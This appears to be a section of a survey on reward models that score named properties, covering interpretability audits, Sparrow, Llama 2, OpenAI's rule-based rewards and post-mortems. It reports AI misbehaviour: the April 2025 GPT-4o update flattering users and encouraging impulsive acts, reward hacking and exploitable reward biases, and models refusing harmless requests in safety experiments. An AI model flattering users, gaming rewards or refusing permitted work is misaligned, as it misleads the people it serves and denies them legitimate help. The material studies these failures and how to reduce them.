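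A fuller audit would apply RATE to each output. Researchers would edit responses for one property at a time, such as correctness or honesty, and record all 19 outputs each time. If the outputs are faithful, the correctness edits should mainly change the correctness output. Some overlap would be reasonable, since a truthful answer is usually also correct.

### Contributions and causes inside the network

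Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined the layers that produce ArmoRM's outputs. The network has 64 components, and the final score is the sum of their direct contributions plus terms for the input and a constant. Nadaf compared the size of each contribution with the result of *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measures how much the score changes.

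Two rankings of the components, by direct contribution and by the effect of patching, had an average correlation of −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for Skywork, an ordinary reward model. The correlation would be close to 1 if large contributions identified important components. On one Skywork pair, the last layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching a component of the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points, because every later layer depends on it.

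The evidence is thin, with one response pair for each of three qualities. For ArmoRM, Nadaf also averaged the 19 outputs' directions instead of weighting them with the gating network, so the analysis doesn't describe the score ArmoRM normally gives. The analysis still shows why an exact breakdown of a score can be a poor guide to what would change that score.

Nadaf also compared the internal directions associated with helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In ArmoRM, their similarity ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, where 1 means identical directions. At 0.954, a change that raises one quality's score will nearly always raise the other's. This shows how closely differently named qualities can overlap, although the directions come from groups of test pairs rather than from the 19 outputs.

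### Do routing weights explain a score?

Some newer reward models use a gating network but learn only from overall preferences, without any property labels. The gating network, called a *router*, reads the prompt and divides the weight among several *experts*, each of which scores the response. Because the experts have no labels, researchers have to name them after training. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) names each expert by looking at the prompts for which it gets the most weight. Its router sent a science question mainly to one expert and a humanities question mainly to another, although the evaluation labelled both "academic".

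Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, object that this shows which prompts an expert receives, but not how it judges the responses. They propose measuring its contribution to the choice:

contribution = routing weight × (expert's score for A − expert's score for B)

If one expert has a weight of 0.8 but scores the responses only 0.1 apart, it contributes 0.08 to the difference in their overall scores. Another with a weight of 0.15 that scores them 2 apart contributes 0.30. Someone judging by the routing weights alone would therefore credit the wrong expert. Likewise, in ArmoRM, coherence would contribute almost nothing to the pasta comparison even with a weight of 0.8, because both responses are equally coherent.

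The researchers trained a 20-expert model on Reddit comments and used three methods to select examples representing each expert. They checked how often each expert preferred the same response as the full model, and how often removing that expert changed the full model's choice.

| Examples selected by | Expert agrees with the model | Removal changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
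| Difference in the expert's scores | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Selecting experts by contribution produced the most agreement, but removing the selected experts did not change the model's choice more often than with the other selection methods. Removal was the only intervention in the comparison. Even in the examples meant to show an expert's role, removing that expert usually left the choice unchanged. Agreement can also be misleading. When the researchers trained the model without encouraging the experts to differ, agreement rose to 99.8% because the experts had learned nearly the same thing, and removing an expert changed only 0.02% of choices.

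Descriptions based on contributions did apply better to new examples. A language model judged whether these examples fitted an expert's description, and its judgements correlated at 0.42 with the expert's contributions. The correlation was 0.34 for a separately trained model with descriptions based on routing weights. The researchers also retrained SARM, which scored only 0.16 on this test and had an accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 68.6% for their own model. Their model had the advantage of starting from an existing reward model, but the result suggests that SARM's good benchmark score may not carry over to other data.

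### Testing explanations by adding and removing

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second language model to explain it. The explainer reads two responses and proposes behaviours that could account for the difference in their scores, such as breaking a process into steps. Another language model then tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The explainer learns to prefer proposals that pass both tests.

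The table shows how often both edits worked, with a 4-billion-parameter explainer.

| Reward model explained | GPT-4o's explanations | Explainer before learning from edits | Explainer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Learning from the edits helped with all three reward models, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, regardless of the explanation, about a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests.

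Predicting the reward model's choices was much easier than explaining them. For FsfairX, the trained explainer's proposals correctly predicted the preferred response 91.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as they passed both edits. A developer who judged explanations by prediction alone would accept many that the edits don't support.

Requiring both edits to work gives some protection against the problem that RATE addresses. If the editing model improves the grammar every time, the score may rise even when it should fall, and the explanation fails the test. The test can still miss side effects that depend on the direction of the edit. For example, breaking a process into steps usually makes a response longer, so a reward model that rewards only length could appear to reward steps.

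He and colleagues used the explainer to look for biases in RM-Mistral and found six, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. To correct such biases, they added the favored features to responses that people had rejected and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. They trained a control model on the same amount of general preference data.

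On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, the targeted data raised FsfairX's accuracy from 70.2% to 77.8% and RM-Mistral's from 70.2% to 78.7%. The controls reached 74.8% and 76.2%, so extra data alone produced more than half of each improvement. On a second test of bias, FsfairX rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with the targeted data and to 65.1% with the control, so the targeting accounted for most of that improvement. Skywork, which started out less biased, gained little on either test.

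### From the reward model to the policy

A faithful explanation of a reward model may still be a poor guide to how a policy trained with it will behave. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a property affects the policy.

Audits are difficult partly because the policy learns only from differences between the responses it produces. Suppose correctness has the largest weight, but the policy gets a hard question wrong in all four of its attempts. The correctness scores are then equal and cancel out. If the attempts differ only in polish, then polish determines which one becomes more likely, even though it has little influence on the score overall. An audit of ordinary response pairs, where correctness varies, would give a very different impression of what the policy learns from the reward model.

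The policy can also start to produce responses unlike any in the audit. Sharma and colleagues found that one kind of sycophancy fell when they selected responses with Claude 2's reward model, but rose during reinforcement learning.

Most tests of these designs evaluate only the reward model, not the policies trained with it. For example, He and colleagues measured their corrected models only on reward-model benchmarks. SparseRM, by contrast, was used to filter training pairs for policies, which then did well on tests of truthfulness and safety. Those results show that the reward model was useful, but not that its individual features had the effects their names suggest.

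Nadaf proposes a more direct experiment: remove the influence of a property such as agreement from the reward model, train a policy with the edited version, and check whether the policy still favours that property. Wu and colleagues did something similar in 2023 by leaving out one of their three reward models at a time and retraining the policy. A developer could do the same with ArmoRM by setting one output's weight to zero, but would also need to check whether the other 18 outputs still reward the same property.

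## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies have also trained public chatbots, or prototypes of them, on both overall preferences and separate judgements of specific properties. Their papers and post-mortems describe larger systems than most experiments do. But a company usually changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the labels caused a result.

### Sparrow: one question per rule

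Sparrow was a research chatbot from DeepMind that answered questions and could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and two kinds of label. People gave overall preference labels by picking the best of several responses. They gave property labels by trying to make the chatbot break a single rule they were shown, then recording whether they had succeeded.

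The researchers wanted to direct people towards faults they lacked data on, and to train classifiers to recognise each fault. To test this, they collected 1,078 conversations. Participants tried to get the chatbot to break a specific rule in half of the conversations, and a general rule against harmful statements in the other half. Other people then judged the conversations against all the rules.

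| Measure | One general rule | Specific rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Classifier's AUC, all training data | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Classifier's AUC, half the training data | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The agreement figures are good evidence that people judge harm more consistently when they have definite rules to apply. The classifier figures are harder to interpret. Both classifiers learned from the same judgements and only one received the rule, but they also produced their answers in different ways, which could account for some of the gap.

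The general rule was still useful. At least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted it (only about 3%) exposed harms that no specific rule covered. Kirk and colleagues want broad questions to catch such "unknown unknowns."

Training Sparrow on preferences alone made people prefer its responses more often, but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced violations. People who tried to make the final version break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The final version did no better than the untrained chatbot on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. They also suspect that many people who gave overall preferences had never seen the rules and unknowingly chose responses that broke them.

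The formula for combining the labels may matter too. Sparrow chose among eight candidate responses using

score = σ(preference score − average preference score) × (product of n rule scores)^(1/n)

where each rule score is the estimated probability that the response follows that rule. Suppose a response has a 90% chance of breaking one of 23 rules and certainly follows the rest. The second factor is then 0.1^(1/23) = 0.90. If its preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66, which beats the 0.50 of an average response that follows every rule. A developer can label a rule separately and still give it very little influence.

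### Llama 2: two reward models

For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta had annotators write prompts and compare two responses to each. They judged helpfulness for some prompts and safety for others, under separate instructions. For the safety prompts, they also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of those pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

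Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta expected a single reward model to struggle with both and trained one for each. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule for combining them:

- If the prompt carries a tag for possible danger, or the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Under this rule, helpfulness can't make up for a safety problem that the system has detected. In Meta's test, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses. An unsafe response that the threshold misses still gets its full helpfulness score if the prompt is untagged.

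Each reward model was better at its own task. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the preferred response 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Meta suggests that the tension between the two goals could confuse a single model. These figures can't confirm that, because they don't include a single model trained on all the labels. Meta also trained each model on some comparisons of the other type.

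In another experiment, Meta kept the amount of helpfulness data constant and increased the amount of safety data. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model refused more harmless requests, a change that neither average reflected. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

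### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method, in which a language model does most of the labelling. OpenAI has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to the company's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

The researchers had found human safety labels slow to update and sensitive to unclear instructions. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other regions. With rule-based rewards, a language-model judge instead estimates the probability that simple statements about a response are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". In simplified form, the reward is

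total = helpfulness score + Σ w(k) × P(statement k is true)

The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to refine the judge's prompts. To set the weights, they generated responses with known faults, ranked them by written rules, and looked for weights that would put each response at least one point above any worse one. If the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a response that assists with a crime and 0.5 to a polite refusal, the weighted statements have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points.

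For comparison, annotators who knew the same policies rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their ratings. Researchers then judged the finished models' responses without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Training data | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
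| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, but the resulting model was somewhat less safe than the one trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 96.0% of the rule-trained model's responses were free of unsafe content, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human ratings. The F1 score weights unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals equally, and even the model with no safety data scored higher on it than the one with human safety ratings. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse than unnecessary refusals might rank the three models differently.

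The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of naming properties, because the labeller changed as well. The human ratings also included too few low-rated refusals of safe requests, so the first model that OpenAI trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before making the comparison in the table, but similar gaps in the data may explain some of the remaining refusals.

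There is better evidence that the rules make a model easier to adjust. Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to the reward model that had learned from human safety ratings, and unnecessary refusals fell by 16%. Adding it to a reward model with outdated safety labels reduced unnecessary refusals by 10% and also improved safety. Neither change required people to relabel the old data, and fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The method does require a capable model as the judge. The smallest model they tried assessed 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest 94%. OpenAI also finds the method harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. It suggests combining rules that enforce specific guidelines with human feedback that helps with qualities such as overall coherence.

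### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

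OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company says it trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the thumbs data probably contributed to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable responses, much as Sharma and colleagues had found with annotators.

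An invented calculation shows how this can happen without a change in the primary signal itself. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Response | Primary signal | User approval | Total, approval weighted 0.2 | Total, approval weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The primary signal prefers the candid response in both cases, but at the higher weight, training favours flattery.

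OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. Results from its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, though OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

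The thumbs data and the user trial had the same weakness, since both measured whether people approved of responses. If people like flattery, it will appear as an improvement in a trial of this kind. Votes on LMArena have a similar problem with safety, because users often vote against models that refuse unsafe requests. The episode is good evidence that a developer can't rely on overall approval to detect a fault that users enjoy.

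OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't describe a version of the update that removed only the thumbs data, so the effect of that signal is the company's estimate. It also doesn't say which labels produced the primary signal. If that signal also came from overall preferences, one kind of overall label had been restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it. A proper test would retrain the update twice, once without the thumbs data and once with the thumbs data and a separate penalty for sycophancy.

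Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company then scored responses for sycophancy as a separate property and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the level of sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users of the faster model, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

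These are large reductions, and a reward aimed at the fault is a plausible cause. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method for the reward and the tests. If it did, some of the improvement could be reward hacking.

### A property reward that spread

A reward for one named property can also go wrong. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

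ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for that style. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The researchers then compared responses to the same training task with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with these mentions higher.

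OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style. Mentions still rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. The company thinks the habit spread because it reused some of the model's responses as training examples. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the researchers found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

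A separate style reward helped OpenAI find the cause because researchers could examine its scores in isolation. They could also have looked for goblins in an overall reward model's scores, but they wouldn't have known which part of the training to remove. The style reward's name didn't help anyone predict the problem because the reward, like Wu and colleagues' relevance reward, changed behaviour that its name doesn't mention.

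### Principles, labels and behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Before the GPT-4o update, a reader could therefore find out how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, but not what it rewarded in training or what the updated model would actually do. Publishing principles, publishing labels and showing that a model follows the principles are separate kinds of transparency.

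OpenAI and Anthropic are most open about their principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework that covers matters such as following instructions and resolving conflicts between them. OpenAI wants the public to be able to "read, inspect, and debate" the behaviour it intends. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the equivalent principles for Claude, and its licence lets anyone reuse the text without asking.

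Anthropic trains Claude on documents that reflect its published constitution and on examples of good behaviour. Its researchers have the impression that teaching the reasons behind good behaviour can work better than examples alone, and that combining the two works best. A reader of the constitution therefore learns something about the training material, but the labels also depend on how a judge applies the principles, as Clifford and colleagues found.

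OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain much less about labels. The GPT-5 card lists the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers as sources of training data. It discloses that OpenAI scored sycophancy, but not how it defined the score or how much the score counted in the reward. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, begins its account of training data in the same general terms. The post-mortems on sycophancy and goblins are more specific about rewards, but OpenAI wrote them after something had gone wrong, and they cover only the signals involved.

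Mu and colleagues came closer to full disclosure in their research on rule-based rewards, releasing their code, examples of the synthetic data for fitting weights, and the prompts they used to judge each statement. However, their experiments used a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and they note that a real product would need to cover many more categories. Nvidia went further with HelpSteer2, publishing the ratings as well as the weights.

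With access to the labels, outsiders investigating the GPT-4o update could have checked whether users gave more thumbs-ups to responses that agreed with them, and the weights would have shown how much this mattered. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an outside review of the episode, had to work from publicly reported information. Publishing users' conversations would raise privacy problems, but a company could release summary figures, such as how often the more agreeable of two responses got more approval.

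Companies can test behaviour without disclosing labels. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Other tests cover particular risks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

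A reported failure rate depends on which conversations were used to measure it. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI measured how common some problems were in real use, and separately tested the model on long, difficult conversations that already contained bad responses from earlier models. A model can fail rarely in real use but often in the difficult conversations, so outsiders need both figures.

Language-model judges do much of this measuring, so the results depend on their accuracy. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 for factual errors, human reviewers checked some of the same claims and agreed with the judge 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the judge tended to spot errors better than people did. The GPT-5 system card reports no comparable check for sycophancy.

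Readers can't tell from good test results which labels produced them, but they would still need tests if the labels were published. Someone who had read the criteria for the Nerdy reward would have expected playful language from the Nerdy personality. They would have had to examine responses to users who had never selected that personality to find that those mentioned goblins too.
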